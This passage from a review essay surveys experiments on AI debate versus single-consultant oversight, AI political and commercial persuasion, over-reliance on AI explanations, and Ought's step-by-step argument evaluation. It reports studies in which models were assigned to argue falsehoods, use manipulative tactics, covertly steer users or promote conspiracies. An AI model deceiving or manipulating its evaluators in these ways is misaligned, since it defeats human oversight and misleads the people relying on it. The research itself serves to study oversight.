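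When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet skilled enough at deceiving or arguing, or that their instructions didn't bring those skills out. Khan and colleagues' later results support the idea that skill matters. AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. Human judges were also less accurate in debates between weaker models.

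The verified quotations matter too. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges were more accurate with the quotations alone than with both, so the debaters' arguments on balance misled at least these judges.

### Short debates that did not help

Written debates had not helped judges in earlier experiments on the same kind of question. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to write a convincing argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the full passage were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish,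 Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and accuracy still didn't improve. In Recchia and colleagues' study, people read a pair of short arguments before chatting, and these also made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

The number of rounds alone probably doesn't explain why one group of experiments failed and the other succeeded. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds, their AI judges did best after one or two. With more rounds, the weaker judges got worse and GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same. Human judges may need more rounds, though, and 44% of those who answered a feedback survey said more than three would be useful.

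The studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had arguments with judges who had none. The later studies mainly compared debate with consultancy, where a judge may hear only the case for a wrong answer. Debate could therefore beat consultancy even if judges did no better with debate than they would alone. Debate did help when the stories were hidden from judges, since Khan and colleagues' judges scored well above the 60% that people scored without arguments. But when judges have knowledge of their own, debate could easily beat consultancy without improving on what they already knew, so it helps to record what they think before they hear any arguments.

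### Judges who start with an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people question AI models about COVID-19 claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. They recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a claim true or false, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, then judged the claim again. The models had relevant sources to cite. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and the researchers analysed 448 with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

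Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The consultancy sessions showed large changes in opposite directions depending on whether the consultant was defending the truth, and these nearly cancelled out in the average.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (448 sessions) | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant defending the right answer (218) | 62% | 84% |
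| Consultant defending the wrong answer (230) | 61% | 37% |

The last row directly measures how easily judges can be manipulated. Judges could question the consultant, but their accuracy was still below chance. Those with mainstream views were easier to mislead than sceptics. Among judges who started with the right answer and met a consultant arguing against it, only 39.5% of those with mainstream views kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

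Most of debate's overall advantage also came from the mainstream group, whose final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The sceptics' 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant. Judges were overconfident in both formats, but less so in debate, where their Brier score was 0.231 compared with 0.335 in consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics on which people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and quantum computers. One question was whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or only funded early research and then lost interest. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no hidden text to quote, so any advantage over the judge came from knowing more and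 arguing better.

The study collected 507 human decisions over five experiments, but the comparison between debate and consultancy on the same question uses only 172 of them. Accuracy among the 92 debate judges rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. Among the 80 consultancy judges, 16 improved and 18 got worse, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultancy judges still gained more confidence, rising from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for the debate judges.

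These results are less decisive than the difference in gains suggests. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Its final accuracy was about nine points above the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could produce in samples this small. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them.

It is also not entirely clear whether the consultancy judges questioned the consultant live. The debate judges read a finished text on a survey page. In the general description of consultancy, the judge asks the consultant questions, and the sessions ran on oTree, which the researchers also used for live chats between participants. This suggests live questioning, but Carro and colleagues never say so outright or show the screen that the consultancy judges saw.

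If the consultancy judges questioned their adviser live, the experiment compared reading two opposing advisers with talking to one. The readers gained more, but the groups differed in both the number of advisers and whether the judge took part. Khan and colleagues' four versions varied these factors separately, and the number of advisers made the difference. If the consultancy judges only read, no human questioned the advisers in the experiment, and its result fits Khan and colleagues' static comparison.

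Carro and colleagues also had several judges discuss debates they had read with each other for three to ten minutes. Accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after), while confidence rose from 66 to 71. The researchers then put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes without discussion. These groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more.

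Khan and colleagues got a larger benefit from pooling separate verdicts, which raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge saw a newly generated debate, so pooling may have evened out weak performances by the debaters as well as mistakes by the judges. It also takes more time, since six verdicts at nine minutes each add up to almost an hour. But for someone with time to spend on a difficult case, there is better evidence for adding independent judges than for letting a single judge ask questions.

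### A consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer

In all the comparisons with consultancy, the experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, however much the model knows. No organisation would adopt this rule in practice. A judge who always trusted the consultant would score 50% under it, but would score 90% with a model that argued for its own answers and was right 90% of the time. Critics can therefore object that debate looks good partly because consultancy is artificially weak.

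Michael and colleagues defend the rule. They designed consultancy so that researchers could study a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model has learned to sound truthful whether or not it is. The even split also gives judges the same starting odds as a debate between one right and one wrong answer. But they acknowledge that a model trained with human feedback may be right more than half the time.

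*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a March 2024 Alignment Forum post in which Fabien Roger proposed an alternative called open consultancy, where the AI chooses which answer to argue for. The AI advising the judge may still be wrong or dishonest, but how often that happens now depends on the model.

Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Their judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% of the time when it defended the wrong one. Suppose that a model picks the right answer with probability *q*, and that judges respond to it in the same way. Their accuracy would then be

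0.84 × *q* + 0.37 × (1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.5 this comes to about 60%, the consultancy result. It reaches 70%, the debate result, when *q* is about 0.7. With a model that is right 90% of the time, judges would score about 79%, nine points better than with debate. But they would score 90% by accepting the model's answer without discussion.

The calculation assumes that judges wouldn't adjust their trust, but people who know a consultant is usually right would probably believe it more often. It also assumes that the model's own mistakes are as easy to detect as the wrong answers experimenters assign. The model's mistakes may be harder to detect, because an error that a capable model fails to catch will probably look plausible to a person too.

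Recchia and colleagues' free-chat experiment is close to open consultancy, though nobody told the assistant to persuade anyone. Its corresponding figures were almost the same, at about 82% and 37.5%. The models and questions differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests the estimate is plausible.

A higher average would not make open consultancy safer against a dishonest model. In the calculation, judges still reach the right answer in only 37% of the cases where the model is wrong, and a dishonest model could be truthful in all the others. Forced consultancy is a poor guide to how accurate people would be with an ordinary assistant, but it shows how accurate they are when the assistant argues for something false. A fair comparison with debate needs both figures. Khan, Michael, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues all assigned the consultant its answer, so none measured how accurate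 human judges are when the consultant chooses its own. Carro and colleagues mention that Kenton and colleagues (2024) let debaters choose their positions, but the judges in that study were language models.

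## Conversation compared with written answers: persuasion and over-reliance

In the debate experiments, judges who asked questions did no better than judges who only read, perhaps because the opposing debater had already done the questioning. A single helper has no opponent, so it could matter more whether the evaluator talks to the helper or reads what it has written. Conversation may help the evaluator find a mistake, but it also gives a mistaken or dishonest helper more chances to persuade them. Persuasion researchers have measured how much more persuasive conversation is than text by randomly assigning people to one or the other.

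### A conversation against a 200-word message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with British adults recruited online. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten turns with a model that argued for a set position, then rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of chatting.

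In a later manuscript, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a message written by GPT-4o shifted people's views by 6.1 points, and one written by GPT-4.5 shifted them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models shifted views by a further 2.94 and 3.60 points, respectively. The researchers describe these gains as 41% and 52%, though 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

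Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or school teaching. Some people read a single message, while others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds. Most versions shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Direct argument in conversation did no better than a generic message, and encouraging people to find their own reasons often worked worst.

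The two results may not conflict. If conversation increases a message's effect by roughly half, it would have added only one or two points here, and Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of two points or more. They also used GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that newer chatbots persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did, an advantage that earlier research had not found.

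Interactive formats were also more persuasive than single messages in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), by about half a standard deviation. But this estimate comes from comparing different studies, with few in each group, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied decisions as well as opinions. Their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards, and the rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model instructed to argue for one option. Participants could then back their view with money, for example by investing a small bonus in the strategy they had chosen.

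On both policy and investments, chatting was more effective than reading cards at strengthening people's views and at reversing them. It was also more effective at getting people to sign a petition on the policy questions and to stake their bonus on the investment questions. The health results were mixed, and people in one of the two chat groups were less likely to strengthen their view than those who read cards.

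About half of the chat participants talked to a model that had been told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about policy, 30.3% of its replies contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% when the model had the same hidden goal but wasn't told to use them. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's policy views, so the tactics seem to have mattered less than the chat itself. However, the researchers presented the cards as summaries of search results, analysts' opinions or product reviews, so people may have responded to the apparent source as well as the format.

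### More text, or the exchange itself?

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 comparison also changed more than the format. The message was 200 words long, while the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so people who chatted probably read far more.

A later experiment varied the length of replies within conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched AI models against elite competitive debaters in text chats about British policy. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers then coached the debaters and, in some chats, limited the AI to replies of about 51 words, sent at a debater's pace. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted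 AI tied with them.

Both versions of the AI averaged about 6.5 turns per conversation, so the unrestricted one wrote roughly 1,900 words and the restricted one about 330. The extra text, or its faster delivery, added about four points to the roughly ten that short, slow replies achieved. A 200-word message achieved only six or seven points in the 2025 experiments, so the exchange itself may add to the persuasive effect. This comparison is weak, though, because the studies used different models and political issues.

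The 2025 experiments suggest that people respond mainly to the amount of information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight persuasion strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tried, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would have to contain about ten more claims than the message to account for the whole 2.94-point gap. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims, although the strongest models made many more.

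If a large amount of apparent evidence is what persuades people, splitting up a task doesn't automatically protect them. Twenty separate answers with several facts each could overwhelm an evaluator as easily as a long chat. Splitting would protect people only if the copies didn't know which conclusion to support, or if the evaluator had less to read.

### When persuasion costs accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from the 2025 conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers in a smaller sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

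Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 drafts at each turn. For two open models from Meta, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had asked for false claims. Raters could produce the same result by rewarding a helper for winning their agreement.

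Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a conversation with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would contain 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. An evaluator would therefore face six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. This result may hold only for political opinions, which a speaker can often defend with facts.

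A false factual claim is harder to defend honestly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. People reported more trust in AI after talking to a model that promoted the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to mislead people. Honest advocacy therefore looks much safer than unrestricted advocacy, but the instruction helps only if the model follows it.

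### Hidden aims

A helper can also have an aim that the evaluator doesn't know about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question.

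An evaluator's session is like the open conversation in that the disputed claim is the main subject, and like the covert one in that a dishonest helper would hide its aim. The small effect in the covert condition is little reassurance for evaluators, because it may be small only because people using a chatbot for everyday purposes seldom raise a particular economic policy.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards sponsored books. Participants browsed a real e-book catalogue and chose a book to receive. When the chatbot promoted sponsored books without disclosing it, 61.2% of people chose one, substantially more than when the experiment relied on the placement of sponsored books alone. Only 17.9% detected the bias. In another condition, the researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books,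 but people still chose more of them with the chatbot than with placement alone. Knowing that a helper has an interest in their choice may therefore not be enough for people to resist its influence.

### Changing an opinion and missing an error

The political experiments can't show whether conversation makes people accept more errors. Policy opinions can't be scored against a correct answer, so a ten-point shift could be an improvement or a mistake. In the 2025 experiments, participants received a fixed fee whatever they concluded and weren't asked to look for flaws in the model's case. Evaluators who expect errors and have a reason to find them might be harder to persuade. The written messages also supported a single conclusion, which makes them a poor substitute for answers to isolated subquestions.

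Greater persuasion could raise average accuracy if the helper is usually right, but evaluators would then correct fewer of its mistakes. Experimenters need tasks with known answers to find out whether conversation makes people defer to the helper more or helps them tell good advice from bad.

### Explanations in a chat or on a dashboard

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) had 306 participants judge whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, first alone and then with a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. XAI, or explainable AI, is a set of methods for showing why a model made a prediction.

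One group saw only the recommendation. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, such as which details about the applicant mattered most, or the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation. One of these groups used a dashboard with a tab for each explanation. Two used a chatbot with a fixed menu of questions, which also prompted one of the groups to check the factors behind their own first decision. The last group could type anything to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which used the same five methods and put the results into words.

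| | No explanations | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Menu chatbot with prompts | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it alone was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it alone was right | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
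| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70% it would have got by accepting every recommendation. The explanations made people agree with the AI more often, but much of this was over-reliance in the strict sense. People who had started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong recommendation more often when they had explanations. With the GPT-4 chatbot, people in this situation kept the right answer only 11% of the time, significantly less often than with the dashboard. Chatbot users also took almost twice as long.

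The menu chatbots did not differ significantly from the dashboard on this measure, so putting explanations into a dialogue was not clearly harmful in itself. The problem may have been GPT-4's fluent answers or the freedom to ask anything. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. The GPT-4 group was also less accurate about which factors drove the AI's recommendations. The researchers' tests found no significant advantage for conversation over the dashboard in understanding or trust, although they claim both in their abstract.

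The dashboard partly resembles separate subquestions, because each tab answers one fixed question. But every tab explains the same recommendation, and none independently checks whether the applicant is creditworthy. The result for the GPT-4 chatbot also needs replication, because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, it had only 61 people, and each saw about three wrong recommendations.

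### The closest test of the two formats

A narrow search found no randomised comparison of free chat with answers to isolated subquestions, though it may have missed one. The closest experiment it found is in *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), which tested two versions of an AI fact-checking system.

The researchers randomly assigned 640 people to the exploratory version, the summary version or unrelated news. In the exploratory version, people could choose to look up the source's record, read existing fact-checks, see the strongest arguments on both sides, or have the system split the claim into subquestions and find evidence for each. The system invited a provisional judgement after each step but gave no verdict. In the summary version, people read a verdict with its supporting sources.

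People judged 83.5% of claims correctly with the exploratory version of Althea, 84.0% with the summary version and 59.1% after reading unrelated news. Based on the reported effect sizes, the difference between the two versions has a margin of error of about five points either way, so neither can have been far better on average.

This is still not a direct test of chat against subquestions. Both versions ran in a chat interface, and subquestions were only one of the four options. The versions also differed in whether they gave a verdict. Guided exploration might have helped people judge the evidence while the lack of a verdict made them less accurate, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The averages combine claims that Althea got right with any that it got wrong, so they don't measure over-reliance.

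About ten days later, the participants judged new claims without Althea. Those who had used the exploratory version were right 58.7% of the time and those who had read summaries 60.8%, no better than people who had read unrelated news, who were right 61.4% of the time. Another group, which had searched for evidence without Althea, scored 73.2% in the original session and 77.1% on the new claims. But Churina and colleagues recruited that group later, and fewer than half came back for the follow-up, so those who did may have been unusually motivated.

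## Judging an argument one step at a time: Ought's 2020 experiment

In the experiments described so far, each evaluator could read everything the helper had written. Ought instead divided an argument among many people, each of whom judged one step without seeing the rest. It published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues. Some people wrote the arguments and others judged them, with no AI involved, because Ought wanted to know whether the method could work before automating it.

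### Judges who could ask questions

Ought first had people split up tasks and solve the pieces. Ought (2018) described those early rounds as exploratory and not meant to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. In March 2019, Ought switched to having people split up the evaluation of finished answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives two reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and solving even a moderately interesting problem in pieces had required extremely large trees of subtasks.

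In the first evaluation experiments, a judge chose between two experts' answers to a question about a music review. One expert was honest and the other was trying to trick the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, but could ask up to six questions. Each question became a new task of the same kind for a different judge, who could ask further questions.

These trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question. Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts, but most of the strategies they found suited only this game. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

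For the 2020 experiment, Ought therefore used short arguments with a fixed structure. The judges could no longer ask questions, so the evidence had to be complete before they saw it.

### Building and judging a claim tree

An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a randomly chosen film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim, writing subclaims to support it and choosing quotations to support each subclaim. An expert arguing for a false claim was in the same position as a consultant assigned the wrong answer.

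A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step. This expert could only use quotations, so they could not explain what was wrong with the argument.

Ought prepared three versions of every argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting and opposing quotations, all in one step. At depth 2, the argument also had subclaims and averaged 4.2 steps. Some participants saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true.

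Nobody judging a step saw the review. However, some people judged more than one step of the same tree, because Ought had too few participants to give each step to a different person. Ought avoided such repeats where it could and discarded judgements from people who said another step had influenced them.

The main analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. At least four people judged each step, making 2,722 judgements in total, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

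### The weakest link

Ought combined the estimates for each step by taking a chosen percentile, and the step passed if the result was above a chosen threshold. For example, if four people answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%. A low percentile gives more weight to the most doubtful judges.

Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its tree passes. This makes sense logically, since an argument with one broken step doesn't establish its conclusion. But it also gives the judges several chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If a tree has *n* sound steps and judges wrongly reject each with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance that the whole tree fails is

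1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, 34% of sound four-step trees fail, and 88% of sound 20-step trees do. To keep the failure rate for 20-step trees to 10%, judges could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 200. In practice, errors probably cluster in badly written trees, which would make the overall failure rate somewhat lower.

The same mistakes make the method look better on false claims. Suppose a false claim rests on one bad step, which judges catch 60% of the time, and three sound steps, each of which they wrongly reject 10% of the time. The tree then fails in 71% of cases. In 11% of all cases, the judges miss the bad step and reject only sound ones. The verdict is still right, but anyone using it to find the flaw would look in the wrong place.

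### Results that depended on the settings

Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth. It looked for the settings that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims that the method accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
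| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Judgements per tree | 17 | 7 | 32 |

The accuracy figures for depths 0 and 1 include two extra trees that lacked enough judgements at depth 2.

People couldn't guess the answers without evidence. At depth 0, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true. That could be useful where accepting a false claim is harmful, but the method also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. With only 49 trees, the 69% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and choosing the settings afterwards probably made it too high.

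The 69% came from extreme settings. Ought used the 1st percentile, which with seven or eight judges is almost the lowest estimate, and a threshold of 23%, so one judge's very low estimate was usually enough to reject a step, and with it the whole tree. Ought also didn't keep the number of judges constant, and steps with more judges were more likely to fail because each additional judge might give a low estimate.

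Such a rule probably did best because participants tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately made the claim false. Participants' estimates for the same step also varied widely. Taking the average would have let more false claims through, so the method relied on at least one person noticing a problem.

Less extreme settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell to 59% and precision to 0.60. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 55%, and the method accepted only a quarter of the true claims. An organisation would have to choose its settings before knowing which claims were true, so these figures matter as much as the best result.

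Still, the judges picked up some differences between true and false claims. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the judges' ratings for each step, nine false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one true claim.

### What splitting the argument added

The comparison between depths 1 and 2 comes closest to testing whether splitting the argument helps. At depth 1, each judge saw all the quotations at once, while depth 2 spread the evidence over several steps. Ought could not tell whether the two depths differed in accuracy, though depth 2 took about four and a half times as many judgements.

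Some depth-2 judges also had more to read. Those who judged a main claim saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of opposing quotations, while depth-1 judges saw 200 of each. Some of the extra text was standard wording that added no information, but the extra length should, if anything, have favoured depth 2.

No group judged a complete depth-2 tree at once, so the experiment does not show how much the isolation helped or hurt. It also does not show whether a conversation would have worked better, because no group could question the experts.

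The experiment does show how much work the method can take. At depth 2, each verdict took 32 judgements, all with written explanations, plus two experts' work on the tree. Even at one minute per judgement, that is about half an hour. The reviews were about 5,000 characters long, which one person could read in about four minutes. Ought used short texts because experts could establish the right answer, and meant the method for material that no single judge could check. But a longer text would probably need a larger tree, and so more judgements.

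### What the judges couldn't see

The researchers examined the errors made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% to find out why verdicts were wrong. They list 12 true claims that the method rejected and nine false claims that it accepted, although the accuracy they report for these settings implies it accepted eight.

For eight of the nine false claims they accepted, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The judges missed that none of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics. The reviewer was excited about the film's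 artistic treatment of history.

Seeing the other steps might not have helped here, because the gap was between the main claim and the subclaims, which the judge saw together. The second expert could have pointed out the gap in one sentence but was only allowed to quote from the review, which contains no statement that the argument lacks a piece of evidence.

Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from other parts of the review, such as a mention that one was a college graduate. But these clues were scattered, and the second expert couldn't fit them into 200 characters. A judge in a conversation could have asked how old the characters were. Irony caused similar trouble, because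 short ironic quotations often seem literal.

True claims could fail when their support was spread over a whole passage. One review described a film about Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in traffic and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence says much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. Indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind contributed to six of the 12 wrongly rejected claims. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight, and under the weakest-link rule one badly chosen subclaim is enough to make a tree fail.

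Ought suggested, but had not tested, letting the second expert write counterclaims, making each step simpler, and building larger trees. Simpler steps and larger trees would leave more room for indirect evidence, but they would also add steps that could be rejected by mistake under the weakest-link rule. The experiment may also have been easier than real use, because the same expert wrote the claim and its tree and was told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well.

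### Can people divide up hard thinking?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that people are generally bad at splitting up intellectual problems and that methods that depend on doing so will fail. Wentworth called the essay an uncharitable rant, meant to convey intuitions and not a fully considered opinion. Its main evidence was that employees constantly struggle to coordinate, even though companies have strong financial reasons to divide work well. For example, a business owner who knows nothing about law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business will usually write a worse contract than one person who understands both.

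Wentworth also pointed to an earlier Ought experiment, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. In 2018, 103 volunteers worked on programming puzzles that would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each volunteer had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone new. They solved four of the 40 puzzles in 48 hours of combined work. On one puzzle, 41 people took a turn without fixing a mistake that was confined to one line of code.

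Goldhaber and Evans drew a weaker conclusion than Wentworth did. They thought relay work by inexperienced players was probably less efficient than working alone, but they had not run a rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with practice. The 48 hours also averaged only 72 minutes per puzzle, so some puzzles may have got less time than one person would need.

The relay was also a poor test of isolated subquestions, because players could see all the earlier notes, though they often lacked the time to read them. One player recalled that on some puzzles they spent the full ten minutes catching up. They made the most progress when the notes set out a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. This suggests that the pieces can be manageable once someone has divided the problem well, although dividing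 it well may be the hard part.

Rohin Shah replied to Wentworth that the relay's failure was predictable. Shah had predicted it, estimating that one puzzle would take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take one person. But Shah thought that copies of an AI model might cooperate better than employees do, because they would have less reason for office politics. Designers would also have to work out a good procedure only once for every copy to follow, whereas a company has to train each new person. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but replied that if the method depends on them, testing them with people should be a high priority.

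They disagreed more about shared goals. Wei Dai, another participant, noted that economists usually explain inefficiency in organisations by assuming that people want different things, which would matter much less among copies. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people had serious coordination problems even when everyone was trying to help. Wentworth added that people in a large tree of assistants would pass on the messages they found most convincing. The claims that reached the top might then be unusually persuasive whether or not they were true, even if everyone was honest.

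That would make a tree of assistants easy to manipulate, but it applies less to the film-review experiment. Each judge contributed only a probability to the verdict, and a fixed rule combined the numbers, so judges couldn't pass a persuasive message to one another. A misleading expert still had to fool at least four people on every step. However, a judge who noticed something important also had no way to tell the others.

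Some commenters objected that large companies achieve things no individual could. Wentworth agreed but said that a hundred people also have a hundred times as many working hours. Factored cognition depends on whether a group can succeed when no member does a large part of the thinking. Production lines show that some problems split well, but making AI safe this way would require almost every subproblem to split well, and a single exception could ruin the plan.

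Another commenter, who had worked on engineering teams of about ten people, explained why splitting up work is hard even when everyone is competent. The best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm, so team members had to keep explaining their work to one another until they all understood much of the project. The judges who read about "brats" had a similar problem, because they needed information from a part of the review they hadn't been given.

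Separate questions can help an evaluator check the parts of an output that split well, if someone reads the rest as a whole. Wentworth's argument about AI safety assumes that every problem must be divisible, but checking one output doesn't require that. The evaluator does need to recognise which parts split well, and Ought's experts often misjudged this even with a one-page review.

### The end of the human experiments

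Ought had stopped running these experiments by the time the results appeared. It later reported that it had ended its factored evaluation work at the end of 2019, and its *Updates* list no later report on such work with people. Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented there that the results didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-ups, but nobody replied in the thread.

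Ought turned to software instead and built Elicit, which was at first a forecasting tool. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still counted factored evaluation among the "yet unproven" approaches and called human work too expensive for the amount of reasoning Ought hoped to support.

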